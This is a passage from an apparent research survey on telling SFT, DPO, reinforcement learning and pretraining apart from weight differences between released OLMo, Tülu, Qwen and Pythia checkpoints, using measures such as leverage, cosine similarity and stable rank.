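DPO and reinforcement learning are much harder to tell apart. Their displacements overlap, and so do their shares of unchanged weights. Tülu 3's DPO stage left 76% of the weights unchanged and its RLVR stage left 79%, which supplies the figure missing from the sparsity study by Mukherjee and colleagues. (That study gave 7.7% for Zephyr's DPO stage, against 26% here. Its tolerance should have made the share higher, not lower, so the two papers probably compared different files.)

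The OLMo 3 figures also bear on that study's explanation that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would have written. Ettinger and colleagues built all of the Think DPO pairs from replies by two Qwen models, a strong one for the better reply and a weak one for the worse. This stage left 79% of the weights unchanged even though the model being trained wrote none of the replies. It may have assigned them fairly high probability anyway.

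Leverage distinguishes some DPO stages from reinforcement learning, but not all. The eight reinforcement-learning updates have values from 388 to 1,508, and three of Ai2's four DPO stages have values above 3,000. The fourth, from the smaller OLMo 2 1B, has a value of 1,452, which is within the reinforcement-learning range. Zephyr's DPO stage, the only one from another developer, has a value of 378, below every reinforcement-learning update. A rule that labels anything above 2,000 as DPO would miss two of these five DPO stages. It would not mislabel any of the reinforcement-learning updates, but those all come from Ai2.

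Comparing stages within one pipeline works better. DPO had about nine times the leverage of the RLVR stage after it in OLMo 3 Instruct, eight times in Think, 36 times in Tülu 3 and 2.6 times in OLMo 2 1B. An analyst with all of a pipeline's checkpoints but no labels could have guessed the order of the two methods correctly in all four. However, one laboratory designed all four pipelines. When Shiromani repeated OLMo 2's DPO stage, the high leverage depended on the loss and the batch size together, so another developer's DPO could easily lack it.

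The RLVR values after DPO are more consistent, ranging from 410 to 665, even though Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 used different algorithms and only Tülu 3 had a KL penalty. These values also make it less likely that the anchor for OLMo 3 Instruct is badly wrong, because a wrong anchor would have mixed in part of a DPO update with a leverage in the thousands and probably raised the value. However, the difference between two DPO runs may not behave like a DPO update.

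### Leverage depends on the test text

Comparing leverage across papers requires using the same text. RL-Zero Math has a leverage of 4,356 on a short file of worked mathematics problems and 235 on a short Wikipedia sample. For RL-Zero IF, the figures are 703 and 345.

These differences may indicate the training task. RL-Zero Math has the highest value on mathematics of the five runs and by far the largest ratio between the two texts, about 19 to 1. Tülu 3's RLVR stage, in which half of the prompts were mathematics problems, has a ratio of about 13 to 1. The other RL-Zero runs have ratios between 2 and 5. With so few runs and at most 1,500 tokens in each text, this is a suggestion to follow up. If the pattern holds, the ratio would complement the main measure by indicating what the developer trained the model to do.

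Shiromani also tried to separate the updates by which weights they change most. Magnitude alignment measures whether an update's largest changes are to the weights that most affect predictions, and a value of 1 means no such tendency. It was 1.2 to 1.3 for SFT, 1.1 to 1.6 for RL-Zero, 1.2 to 2.0 for RLVR after DPO and 0.8 to 5.3 for DPO. These ranges overlap too, and rounding to bf16 can raise the higher values further.

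### Method or distance?

The released stages ended at very different distances from their anchors, so SFT might have low leverage simply because it moved the weights so far. To test this, Shiromani trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each method and measured leverage during training.

The SFT and DPO runs used UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, for 600 steps. The GRPO runs used the GSM8K word problems for 150 steps, with four answers per problem and a reward of 1 for the correct final number. Each method was run at three learning rates, and all runs kept 32-bit weights during training.

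| Method | Learning rate | Relative displacement, first to last checkpoint | Leverage, first to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00024 to 0.0013 | 267 to 35 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 to 0.0060 | 59 to 8.0 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 to 0.037 | 21 to 6.7 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00009 to 0.00032 | 728 to 509 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00091 to 0.0029 | 198 to 92 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0091 to 0.030 | 65 to 25 |
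| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00013 to 0.00034 | 283 to 300 |
| GRPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00040 to 0.00095 | 249 to 294 |
| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0013 to 0.0023 | 256 to 232 |

Leverage fell with distance in every SFT and DPO run. Each doubling of the displacement cut leverage by about 60% in the middle SFT run and nearly 40% in the middle DPO run. Leverage stayed roughly level in the GRPO runs.

Distance accounts for much of the gap in the released models. In the SFT run that went furthest, leverage had already dropped to 6.7 at a displacement of 0.037, close to the 5.4 of OLMo 3's Think SFT at 0.150. A very short SFT run resembled reinforcement learning, with a leverage of 267 at a displacement of 0.00024, compared with 283 to 300 for GRPO over about the same distance.

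DPO and GRPO even switch order as displacement grows. At a displacement of 0.0003, DPO had the higher leverage, about 500 against 300. At 0.002, DPO had fallen to about 115, while GRPO was still above 230. Because their curves cross, no fixed threshold can separate the two methods. SFT and DPO also reversed order in a single pair of runs on a 7B model, with SFT at 804 and DPO at 647 for a displacement of 0.0005.

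Some difference between methods remains when the distances match. At a displacement of about 0.0013, GRPO had a leverage of 256, while the two SFT runs that passed near that point had 35 and 59. This is the paper's best evidence that leverage depends on the method itself. However, the GRPO runs used mathematics problems and the SFT runs used general chat, so the data could explain part of the difference. Running SFT on worked GSM8K solutions would help show how much.

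### Could the shape of the curve identify the method?

If leverage falls during SFT and DPO but stays level during reinforcement learning, an analyst with several checkpoints from one stage could look at the trend in leverage instead of its value. Thirteen released checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B support this idea, since their leverage stayed between 480 and 620 over 2,400 steps.

DPO doesn't always follow the pattern. When Shiromani used the length-normalized DPO loss without the rest of Ai2's recipe, leverage stayed flat or rose slightly as the weights moved. A flat trend could therefore come from either reinforcement learning or this kind of DPO.

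When the five released RL-Zero runs are ordered by displacement, leverage falls from each run to the next, from 1,508 for General to 388 for Code. The runs trained on different tasks, so leverage could still stay level within one run. But it may also fall during long reinforcement-learning runs on a 7B model, which the short GRPO runs on a 0.5B model would not have shown. Measuring leverage at the Code run's step checkpoints would test this directly.

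### What leverage can still be used for

Leverage can't identify a method by itself. Among the released post-training stages, a value near 5 with a displacement above 0.1 points to SFT, but the displacement alone would too. A value in the thousands points to DPO as Ai2 practises it. All the reinforcement-learning updates lie between about 200 and 1,500, but short SFT runs and DPO runs also pass through that range, so a value there could come from any of the three methods.

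Leverage is more useful for comparing stages at a known displacement. An analyst who suspects a stage was reinforcement learning could train short SFT, DPO and GRPO runs from its anchor, stop each at the same displacement as the stage, and see which one it most resembles. Those runs would have to cover a range of recipes, because the released DPO stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had 3 to 73 times the leverage of Shiromani's plain runs at 7B. Training entirely in bf16 also lowered leverage by up to a factor of seven, so the number format matters too.

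All of this assumes the developer isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a developer took the RL-Zero Math model and added random noise with ten times the norm of its training update. Leverage, by its definition, would fall from 710 to about 8, and the displacement would rise from 0.0013 to 0.013. Both figures would look like those of a modest SFT run. The noise would change the model's predictions only about a seventh as much as the training had. This is arithmetic, and none of these papers tested it on a real model, but it suggests that a developer could easily disguise reinforcement learning from this particular test.

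## OLMo 2: a stage that can be repeated and a base that did not match

The OLMo 3 comparisons depend on the assumptions that Ai2 named the right anchor for each stage and that a second run of the same recipe would give a similar update. Researchers have tested both assumptions on the smallest model in OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 family. This model has about one billion weights (1B).

Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the model card for the base, lists four sizes (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B), each with a base, an SFT, a DPO and a final RLVR checkpoint. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was GRPO at 1B and 32B and PPO at 7B and 13B. Ai2 published the training code as well, and a collection page, Ai2's *olmo 2*, links to the data, including about 378,000 preference pairs for the 7B model and 29,900 RLVR prompts for the three larger ones. (A later section describes a controlled study that used OLMo 2 to test for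 exposure to training data.)

The 1B model went through SFT, DPO and then two stages of RLVR. The card for the final model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, lists its parent as a model called RLVR1, which is missing from the base card's list of core releases. The pair from the DPO checkpoint to the final model therefore spans both RLVR stages, though "RLVR" is still the right label for the method.

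This affects a result in the previous section, where Shiromani found that leverage stayed level across thirteen RLVR checkpoints of this model, 200 steps apart. (According to Ai2's card, the weights were saved every 20 steps.) Ai2 stores these checkpoints with the final model, so they may all come from the second stage. If so, each of the thirteen updates would contain the entire first stage, because Shiromani measured them from the DPO checkpoint. That could make the trend look flatter than it was. Measuring them from RLVR1 would show whether it did, if Ai2 has made that model public.

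The later stages changed what the model can do. According to Ai2's model card, its GSM8K score rose from 52.1 after SFT to 59.0 after DPO and 68.3 after RLVR, while its safety score fell from 93.2 to 89.9 and then 87.6.

### The default base is the wrong anchor

Ai2 publishes its models on Hugging Face, where one repository can hold many versions of a model and the default version is called "main". Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025) lists the base repository as the SFT model's parent without naming a version, and the base card calls main the final checkpoint. A researcher would naturally take main as the anchor.

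Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this by computing the cosine between the two sets of weights:

cosine = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists of weights. If training moves a toy model's weights from (3, 4) to (3, 4.005), the cosine between the old and new weights is above 0.9999. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Long lists of unrelated random numbers also have a cosine very close to 0, because their positive and negative products nearly cancel.

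Altaf found a cosine of 0.00 between OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint and the main version of its base across all 112 matrices, whereas seven other pairs of base and instruct models had cosines of 0.99 or more. The base repository also holds checkpoints from three midtraining runs as separate branches, and the last checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. This fits the base card, which says that Ai2 used only the third run for the 1B model and that the first two were exploratory. Altaf therefore took the third run's last checkpoint as the true anchor.

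Geometry supports that choice. If two weight vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. A cosine similarity of 0.995 therefore gives a relative displacement of 0.10, close to the 0.098 Altaf measured for the SFT stage.

The two exploratory runs have a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, so they would pass a threshold of 0.99. The same formula would give a displacement of about 0.13, but nearly half of its square would come from the difference between midtraining runs, not from SFT. An analyst with several plausible anchors should therefore compare all of them and use the closest.

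Displacement can't replace the cosine check, because a genuine descendant can have a larger displacement than a mismatched pair. The mismatched pair here would have a displacement of about 1.4 times the length of the base's weights, which is suspiciously large for SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developer trained heavily on mathematics, is a genuine descendant with a displacement of 1.56. Altaf found cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 for it and two similar models.

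The cause of the mismatch is unknown. Altaf concludes that the two models don't share their starting weights, but has not confirmed the cause with Ai2. A cosine of 0 doesn't quite prove that conclusion, because reordering a network's internal units, with matching changes in every layer, gives a model that behaves identically but has a cosine near 0 with the original. A developer could do this to hide an anchor, though there's no sign that Ai2 did.

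Ai2 has also published *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which holds checkpoints from a second run of early pretraining that started from the original model's initial weights. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so anyone can measure how quickly the cosine between them falls. That measurement would help calibrate the check.

The cards contain at least one other error. The SFT card says that its repository holds checkpoints from RLVR training and gives a command for loading step 200, although SFT came before any RLVR. Someone probably copied the passage from the final model's card, which has almost the same wording. Errors in the cards become label errors for a classifier trained on released models. Checking the cosine for every pair would at least catch the wrong parents.

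### Measuring the rank of an update

Altaf mainly studies rank, another property researchers have used to describe updates. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, and any matrix can be split into separate directions. Each direction turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs, with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of directions whose strength isn't zero. An update would be narrow if it had few directions and diffuse if it had many.

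Real updates use every direction at least slightly, so researchers need a softer measure. Two that Altaf compares are

threshold count = (number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁) / r

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² · r)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and r is the greatest number of directions the matrix could have. Both measures ignore the overall size of the update.

Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with strength 5 and 99 with strength 1. All 100 clear the threshold of 0.05, so the threshold count is 1.00 and the update looks completely diffuse. The stable rank is (25 + 99)/(25 × 100), or about 0.05, so the update looks very narrow. Both measures are accurate, because the update has one strong direction and 99 weaker ones.

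Altaf reports each measure next to its value for a random matrix of the same shape, because neither number is very informative without a comparison. A matrix of random noise with m rows and n columns has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)². Dividing by r gives about 0.25 for a square matrix, so a value of 0.25 is not by itself evidence of structure.

The measures give very different results for how far an update falls below noise. When Altaf fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on instructions, the update's threshold count was 0.973, against 0.996 for noise, or 2% lower. Its stable rank was 0.097, against 0.436 for noise, or 78% lower. The update was 12%, 25% and 50% below noise by three other common measures. Mukherjee and colleagues described the updates in their sparsity study as nearly full rank (99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum), but they were counting directions, and almost any update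 would look full by such a count.

A stable rank far below that of noise is still weak evidence that an update is real. OLMo 2's SFT update has a stable rank of 0.080 when measured from the true base, compared with 0.336 for noise. The difference between the SFT model and the unrelated main version has a stable rank of 0.077, so a researcher who mistakenly used the main version as the base would have got almost the right value and had no reason to doubt it.

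### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf applied these measures to thirteen pairs of released models. In the table, "above rounding" is the share of an update's directions that are stronger than bf16 rounding could produce. Altaf set that threshold by simulating the rounding error in both checkpoints and taking the strength of its strongest direction. "Size" is relative displacement as a percentage.

| Update | Size | Weights unchanged | Threshold count | Above rounding | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
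|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M, base to instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% | 0.971 | 96% | 0.086 | 0.354 |
| SmolLM2 360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% | 0.964 | 95% | 0.039 | 0.356 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.959 | 91% | 0.075 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 0.990 | 97% | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 0.969 | 78% | 0.051 | 0.432 |
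| Qwen3 0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% | 0.989 | 99% | 0.124 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3 8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.980 | 97% | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.939 | not computed | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.908 | 13% | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RLVR | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.922 | 3% | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, from base | 89% | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100% | 0.194 | 0.434 |
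| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, from base | 92% | 0.1% | 0.987 | 100% | 0.191 | 0.432 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, from base | 156% | 0.1% | 0.990 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.432 |

Only the three OLMo 2 rows separate the stages of post-training. SFT moved the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and RLVR each moved them by less than half a percent. The full update from the base to the final model matches the SFT update in size and stable rank to within 0.001.

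The stable ranks of DPO and RLVR, 0.012 and 0.013, are far below SFT's 0.080. This gap is not a reliable test, because stable rank can't distinguish DPO from RLVR and rounding distorts both values. Only 13% of the DPO update's directions and 3% of the RLVR update's rise above the rounding floor, although the threshold count is above 0.90 for both. Altaf's simulation probably overstates the rounding error, because two checkpoints often round a barely moved weight to the same value and the errors cancel. Even so, Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from these two rows.

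The table's 0.0% for weights unchanged by SFT is weak evidence about the training, because Ai2 stored the true anchor in a 32-bit format, whose values would rarely match those in a 16-bit file even where training had changed nothing. Rounding the anchor to bf16 first would make the count meaningful. The table's sizes for the DPO and RLVR updates, 0.4% and 0.3%, are about five times what Shiromani found for the same checkpoints (0.085% and 0.053%). This may be because Altaf left out the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and back, while Shiromani counted every weight. A classifier trained on one convention would misclassify data that follows the other.

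Rank is even less informative without an anchor. Altaf confirmed that post-training hardly changes the effective rank of the finished weights, with a difference of only 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B. Some researchers have concluded from such small changes that post-training is superficial. But adding a random update of the same size to the base changed effective rank by only about 0.5%, while cutting the model's GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Since effective rank changes so little even when a model is badly damaged, it is unlikely to reveal how the model was trained.

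### What the shape of an update depends on

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes a low stable rank, so Altaf ran controlled experiments on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Each was trained on four kinds of text, with the same settings and number of tokens: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled.

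| Training text | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise, for comparison | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave nearly the same stable rank. On SmolLM2 the three values differed by more than chance, since a second run changed each by at most 0.0003. But the value for instructions fell between the other two, so stable rank did not set instruction training apart on either model.

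Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values), compared with 8% for instructions. Altaf tested whether this was because scrambled text mainly teaches the model to favour common words, but other updates showed the same tendency, so the result remains unexplained.

Stable rank depended more on the model than on whether the training data was instructions, Wikipedia or code. The same instruction data gave a stable rank about four times as high on Qwen as on SmolLM2, so a classifier that used stable rank across families would largely be recognizing the family. A fixed threshold wouldn't isolate OLMo 2's DPO and RLVR updates either, because ordinary language-model training on scrambled text gave SmolLM2's update a lower stable rank than both.

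Altaf then tested preference training by running DPO twice from the Qwen model after SFT, both times on the same 10,000 preference pairs. For the second run, Altaf swapped the better and worse replies in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better reply 65% of the time and the second 51%, no better than chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055).

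Their strongest directions also overlapped. Altaf measured the overlap between the top 16 directions of two updates, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.04 or less. The real DPO update scored 0.27 with the swapped one and 0.28 with the update from a second run on real preferences. At this strength of training, the update barely indicates whether the model learned the preferences.

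That is a serious problem for inferring alignment from the rank of an update. It is a smaller problem for identifying the training method, because both runs used the DPO loss and both deserve the label "DPO". Identifying the method depends on whether DPO updates have a different shape from SFT updates. DPO had a lower stable rank than SFT on the same model, 0.053 against 0.097. However, Altaf ran DPO at a quarter of the learning rate and for less than a third as many steps, and it moved the weights about an eighth as far. An SFT run stopped at the same distance would show how much of the gap comes from the method. The experiments include no reinforcement learning.

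The directions may be more informative about the data. Directions from two runs on the same kind of text overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for runs on different kinds. The contrast was much larger on SmolLM2, at 0.34 to 0.51 against 0.12 to 0.13. An analyst who suspected a particular data set could train on it from the same anchor and compare the directions.

### Repeating the DPO stage

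With a public anchor, data set and recipe, researchers can also check a label more directly by running the stage again. Shiromani did this for the 1B model's DPO stage, starting from Ai2's SFT checkpoint. The recipe uses the length-normalized loss from Tülu 3 with β = 5, a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. It makes one pass over 378,301 preference pairs in 2,955 steps. Shiromani ran it twice, with the data in a different order each time.

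| | Ai2's release | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.000852 | 0.000859 | 0.000855 |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
| Weights unchanged after rounding to bf16 | 47.9% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

Both repeats came within 1% of the released model's displacement and 4% of its leverage, which compares an update's effect on predictions with that of random noise of the same size. If Ai2 had trained the model in some undisclosed way that affected these measures, the repeats would probably have differed more, so the evidence for the label no longer comes entirely from Ai2's own account.

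The check also took little compute, at 8.6 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips per run. That is encouraging for agreements that would audit declared training by repeating it, although a frontier model would need far more.

The repeats could match on three summary figures and still have produced different updates. In Altaf's experiments, two DPO runs with different seeds and different samples of the data had nearly the same stable rank but overlapped by only 0.28 in their strongest directions. Shiromani's repeats all used the same data, so they may agree more closely, but the displacement and leverage figures can't show whether they do.

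Behaviour can also vary between runs. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied whether chat models adapt to a user's dialect. They ran DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with Ai2's recipe, on part of its preference data plus 60,000 pairs that favoured replies in African American English or Singlish. They compared replies to a request in dialect with replies to the same request in Standard English. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ. On dialect features outside the training pairs, four runs scored 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. All four moved in the same direction, but a researcher who had run only the first would have reported an effect about three times as large as in the others.

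### Which parts of the recipe matter

Shiromani also ran a plain DPO recipe from the same anchor. It used the standard loss, a β of 0.1, a batch size of 8, a constant learning rate and UltraFeedback as the preference data. At a displacement of 0.00084, three plain runs had leverages between 237 and 311, while the two repeats of Ai2's recipe had 1,472 and 1,508.

To find the cause of this gap, Shiromani changed parts of Ai2's recipe and compared the results at a displacement of 0.0005. The table gives averages over up to three runs.

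| Recipe | Leverage | Ai2's recipe divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's recipe | 2,353 | 1.0 |
| Shorter limit on text length (768 tokens, not 2,048) | 2,307 | 1.0 |
| Constant learning rate | 2,113 | 1.1 |
| UltraFeedback as the data | 1,282 | 1.8 |
| Constant learning rate and batch size of 8 | 573 | 4.1 |
| Standard loss and UltraFeedback | 511 | 4.6 |
| Standard loss | 323 | 7.3 |

The loss and the batch size account for most of the difference, but only in combination. Using Ai2's loss in the plain recipe, which has a batch size of 8, gave a leverage of 256 to 271, no higher than before. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 with the standard loss on Qwen2.5-0.5B also made no difference. It is unclear why Ai2's loss needs a large batch.

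The effect of the data also depends on the loss. Switching from UltraFeedback to Ai2's preference data raised leverage from 1,282 to 2,353 with Ai2's loss, but lowered it from 511 to 323 with the standard loss and the other settings unchanged. A fixed multiplier for each component therefore can't correct for its effect.

Ai2's loss differs from the standard one by dividing by length and using a higher β, and Shiromani tested these changes separately only under the plain settings. Dividing by length with β at 0.1 gave leverages of 614 and 853 in two runs, while raising β to 5 without the division gave 182 and 197. This suggests that the division accounts for the high leverage, but the result might differ at a batch size of 128. Tülu 3's DPO stage is consistent with this, since it used the same loss, β and batch size and had the highest leverage of any released update, but Shiromani repeated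 only the 1B stage of OLMo 2.

These results weaken the previous section's rule of thumb that DPO has higher leverage than the RLVR stage after it. In the plain DPO run that Shiromani reports from start to finish, leverage fell from 415 to 205, staying below the 480 to 620 of OLMo 2's RLVR checkpoints. If Ai2 had used the plain recipe, an analyst who ranked the two stages by leverage would probably have swapped their labels.

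Two DPO runs can differ more from each other than one of them differs from a reinforcement learning run, so a label should name the recipe as well as the method.

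## Pythia: pretraining checkpoints as the comparison class

Nearly all the labelled pairs so far are stages of post-training. A classifier trained only on these pairs must assign one of their labels to every model, even if the developer only continued pretraining. Under a ban on reinforcement learning, this mistake could lead to a false accusation. The classifier therefore also needs examples of weights that changed without any post-training.

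*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 base models from the research group EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million weights (70M) to 12 billion (12B). EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each run used about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, and models trained on the same version of the text saw it in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. A published tool reconstructs the exact batch of text used at any step.

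Pythia has no official post-training stage. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* contrasts the model with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Pythia's own checkpoints therefore show how weights change without SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, but not what those methods do to weights.

### Finding hard examples

Any two checkpoints of one Pythia model give an update whose correct label is "pretraining". A single model provides 11,781 such pairs, but they overlap and all come from one run, so they amount to far fewer independent examples.

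Most of them are also too easy to tell from post-training. OLMo 3's pretraining windows moved the weights hundreds of times as far as its RL-Zero runs and had a leverage near 1, so a classifier could separate the two by the size of the weight change alone. The end of a pretraining run is harder. Pythia 6.9B's learning rate falls from a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 2.4 times the peak of 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Tülu 3's 8B SFT stage. Both stages use next-token prediction, so they differ mainly in their text and length.

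A researcher could get a closer match by resuming pretraining from a late checkpoint on the batches that came next, and stopping once the weights had moved as far as they do in a real post-training stage. If a test could still distinguish the resumed pretraining from the post-training, the distance moved couldn't be the reason.

Biderman and colleagues also changed models' behaviour through pretraining alone. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. An analyst who saw only the outputs might have wrongly attributed the lower bias to preference training.

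The training text for the deduplicated models contains only 207 billion tokens, so they start a second pass through it at around step 98,700. Comparing windows just before and after that step would also show whether a measure changes when the model has seen the text before. But one earlier exposure may be too little to matter.

### Size, step or method?

The training method is the same throughout Pythia, so any measure that varies across the suite must depend on something else. Size is an obvious candidate, but it is confounded with the learning rate, which falls from 10⁻³ at 70M to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 12B. Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models had the same confound.

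Two pairs of neighbouring sizes share a peak learning rate. One is 410M and 1B, but EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bf16 because its weights became corrupted late in training in fp16, another 16-bit format. The other pair, 6.9B and 12B, looks better for isolating the effect of size. These two models also had the same text, order and batch size, and the larger has nearly twice as many weights. A difference between them over the same steps would suggest an effect of size, although each is a single run, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

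EleutherAI also kept an earlier version of the suite online. In that version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with twice the current batch size, and the learning rates of the 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero instead of a tenth of their peak. Measuring both versions would help show how much these settings matter, although the newer runs also used a different attention implementation, which could also cause differences.

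Different properties of a model settle at different points in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 checkpoints at each of six Pythia sizes and compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The preference for correct forms began to grow within about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The models' internal representations of words kept changing until after 100 billion tokens, and in OLMo 3 until about 2 trillion. A classifier that used those representations could mistake an early checkpoint for a different kind of training.

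Some properties depend on both model size and training step. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered questions more accurately when the key terms were more common in the pretraining text. Smaller models and earlier checkpoints of the larger ones largely lacked this pattern.

### How much runs differ by chance

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated Pythia's pretraining with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M. With the original runs, this gives ten runs per size. The seed sets the initial weights and the order and grouping of the text, while the rest of the recipe stays the same.

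They compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. From about step 10,000, runs with different seeds had a κ of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, two models with that κ give the same answer on about 62.5% of questions. An analyst who finds a κ of 0.5 between two separately pretrained models can't attribute the disagreement to post-training, at least at these sizes.

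Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs defaulted to the same wrong choices. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that two models had similar training.

To compare the weights, they summarized each checkpoint with statistics, including the overall length of the weights and the spread of their singular values. They then fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Forty-eight of the fifty runs passed through the states in order. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which also had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from the other runs' long before their scores did.

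Two of the ten 410M runs had clearly unusual weights even though all ten used the same training method. A classifier based on weight statistics might misclassify such a run as a different kind of training, so these two are useful test cases. A researcher who ran only two or three seeds could easily have missed them, or assumed that one was typical.

The extra runs could also help with the anchor problem in OLMo 2. Altaf concluded from a cosine of 0 that OLMo 2's SFT model and the default version of its base had different starting weights. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three 160M runs that vary only the order of the text and three that vary only the initial weights. The first three share their starting weights, so the cosines between them at the end of training would show how similar such runs remain after full pretraining. If those cosines are also near 0, Altaf's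 conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine alone.

According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*, the address labelled as the 31M model trained on the standard Pile held a model trained on the deduplicated version until 27 February 2026. PolyPythias came out before that correction and used the standard Pile for its new runs. If its original 31M run came from that address, that run differed from the other nine 31M runs in data as well as seed.

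### PPO against a learned reward model

If all the pretraining examples came from Pythia and all the post-training examples from OLMo and Tülu, a classifier could get every answer right just by recognizing Pythia. Adding versions of Pythia that other researchers have post-trained helps prevent this.

The best documented set comes from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced an early OpenAI experiment in which a model learns to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned Pythia on summaries written by people. To make a reward model, they copied the SFT model, added an output that gives a single score, and trained it on pairs of summaries with the loss

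−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the score and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If the better summary scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is about 0.31, and it shrinks as the gap grows.

In the PPO stage, the SFT model writes summaries of up to 53 tokens and the reward model scores them. A summary that doesn't end properly within that limit gets a score of −1. The total reward is the score minus β times a KL penalty, as in Tülu 3's RLVR stage. Here β is 0.05, and the penalty is measured from the SFT model and summed over the summary's tokens. A summary with a score of 4.5 and a KL of 20 gets a total reward of 3.5.

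Huang and colleagues started from the deduplicated Pythia models at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B and trained SFT, reward and PPO models at each size with four seeds. They link to all 36 checkpoints. They also trained DPO models at the same sizes with four seeds, but their list of checkpoints doesn't include them.

| Stage | Anchor | Training examples | Batch size | Updates | Checkpoints listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
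| SFT | base | 116,722 human summaries | 128 | about 900 | 12 |
| Reward model | SFT | 92,858 comparisons | 64 | about 1,450 | 12 |
| PPO | SFT | 1,000,000 summaries by the model | 512 | about 7,800 | 12 |
| DPO | SFT | 92,858 comparisons | 64 | about 1,450 | none |

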